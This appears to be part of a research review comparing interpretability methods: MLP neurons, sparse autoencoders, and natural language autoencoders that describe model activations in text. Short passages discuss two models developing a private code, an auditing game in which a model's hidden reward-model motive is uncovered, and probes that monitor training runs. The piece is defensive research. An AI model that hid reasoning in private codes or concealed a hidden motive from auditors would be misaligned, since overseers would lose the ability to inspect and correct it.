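The news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) collects some early reactions to Cammarata's essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Neel Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the overall picture much.

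*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) gave a more specific reply. It kept the 2.9% limit on the rise in loss and measured how many neurons per token 23 open models needed to stay within it. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, Gemma 3 27B. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000, an average of about 4,600 in each of its 62 layers.

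The Gemma Scope 2 autoencoders, by comparison, were trained with a target of 10 to 150 active latents at each site. The two numbers are not directly comparable, because these autoencoders would not keep the loss within 2.9% if they replaced every layer at once. The comparison still shows that a neuron can be easy to describe even when a complete description of one token is much too long to read.

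Mixture-of-experts models may also make neurons look more selective than they are, because the router has already sorted the tokens by expert. In two such models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. They had not yet repeated this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues studied.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises a different concern. One of the original reasons for interpretability research was to explain and anticipate behaviour that nobody expected, including in situations unlike the training data. Good descriptions of what neurons do on ordinary text may not be enough for that.

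Neurons also cover only one part of the model, the MLPs. The residual stream also contains the token's embedding and everything the attention layers have added. The harmful-intent probes and many of the large autoencoders read the residual stream. Templeton and colleagues found that most of the residual-stream latents they sampled did not closely follow any single neuron in an earlier layer. A researcher can therefore use neurons in place of a transcoder, but not in place of a dictionary for the residual stream.

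### Explanations in words

A latent still needs interpreting, even if the dictionary is good. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents this as a reason to look for a method whose output people can read directly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues kept the idea of an autoencoder but replaced the sparse code with text. One language model, the verbaliser, receives an activation h and writes a description z. A second, the reconstructor, receives only z and has to recover h:

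loss = ‖h − reconstructor(z)‖²

Both models start as copies of the subject model. They first practise on summaries that another language model has written, because without this step the verbaliser produces nonsense. The joint training then repeats the following steps:

1. The verbaliser writes several descriptions of each activation.
2. The reconstructor turns each description back into a vector.
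3. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression to reduce its error.
4. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a smaller error.

Explained variance is about 0.3 to 0.4 after the practice stage and 0.6 to 0.8 after full training. The loss doesn't require the descriptions to be truthful or readable, so the two models could in principle develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, which suggests that most of the information is in the words' ordinary meaning.

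The method helped find an unexpected problem during the Opus 4.6 audit. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions repeatedly mentioned Russian well before the model began its reply, as if it had inferred that the user's first language was Russian. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer.

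In the auditing game, agents with this tool could discover the hidden motive without access to the training data. The comparison with sparse autoencoders is somewhat uneven because the verbaliser started as a copy of the altered model, which had already learned about the fictional study. Success also depended on choosing the right layer, since a verbaliser trained on a later layer produced descriptions that mentioned individual biases but not reward models.

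The descriptions' main weakness is that they contain many false statements. For example, a description of a text about Korean history may name a source that the text never mentions. Broad themes are more reliable than details, and claims that recur over several tokens are more likely to be true. More training did not make false claims noticeably less common.

The methods differ in what a reader can check:

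| Question | Sparse autoencoder | MLP neurons | Natural language autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| What in the activation led to this reading? | The encoder row shows which direction raised the score | The neuron's input weights show this | There is no way to tell |
| Where else does it occur? | One can run the encoder over a large body of text | One can record the neuron over a large body of text | One can search the descriptions, but each takes about 500 tokens to write |
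| Is the reading correct? | One can test the latent's description on new texts | One can test the neuron's description on new texts | One can check claims about the text, but claims about the model's reasoning need other evidence |
| Does it affect the output? | One can add or remove the latent's direction | One can change the neuron's value | One can edit the description and add the resulting change in the reconstruction |

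The last test worked about half the time in one experiment. Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme and had apparently planned to end on "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, changed the related words to match, and added the difference between the two reconstructions to the activation. The model then often ended the line with "mouse" or "house".

The second row matters most for compute. For a 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, the joint training took a day and a half on 16 GPUs, and reading every token of a transcript becomes impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens. An autoencoder or a linear probe needs only a small calculation per token, so it could monitor a whole training run. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the descriptions to generate hypotheses and then testing those with other methods. A sparse autoencoder can do some of that testing,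 as it did with the rigged calculator, but only if its dictionary has latents for the concepts involved.
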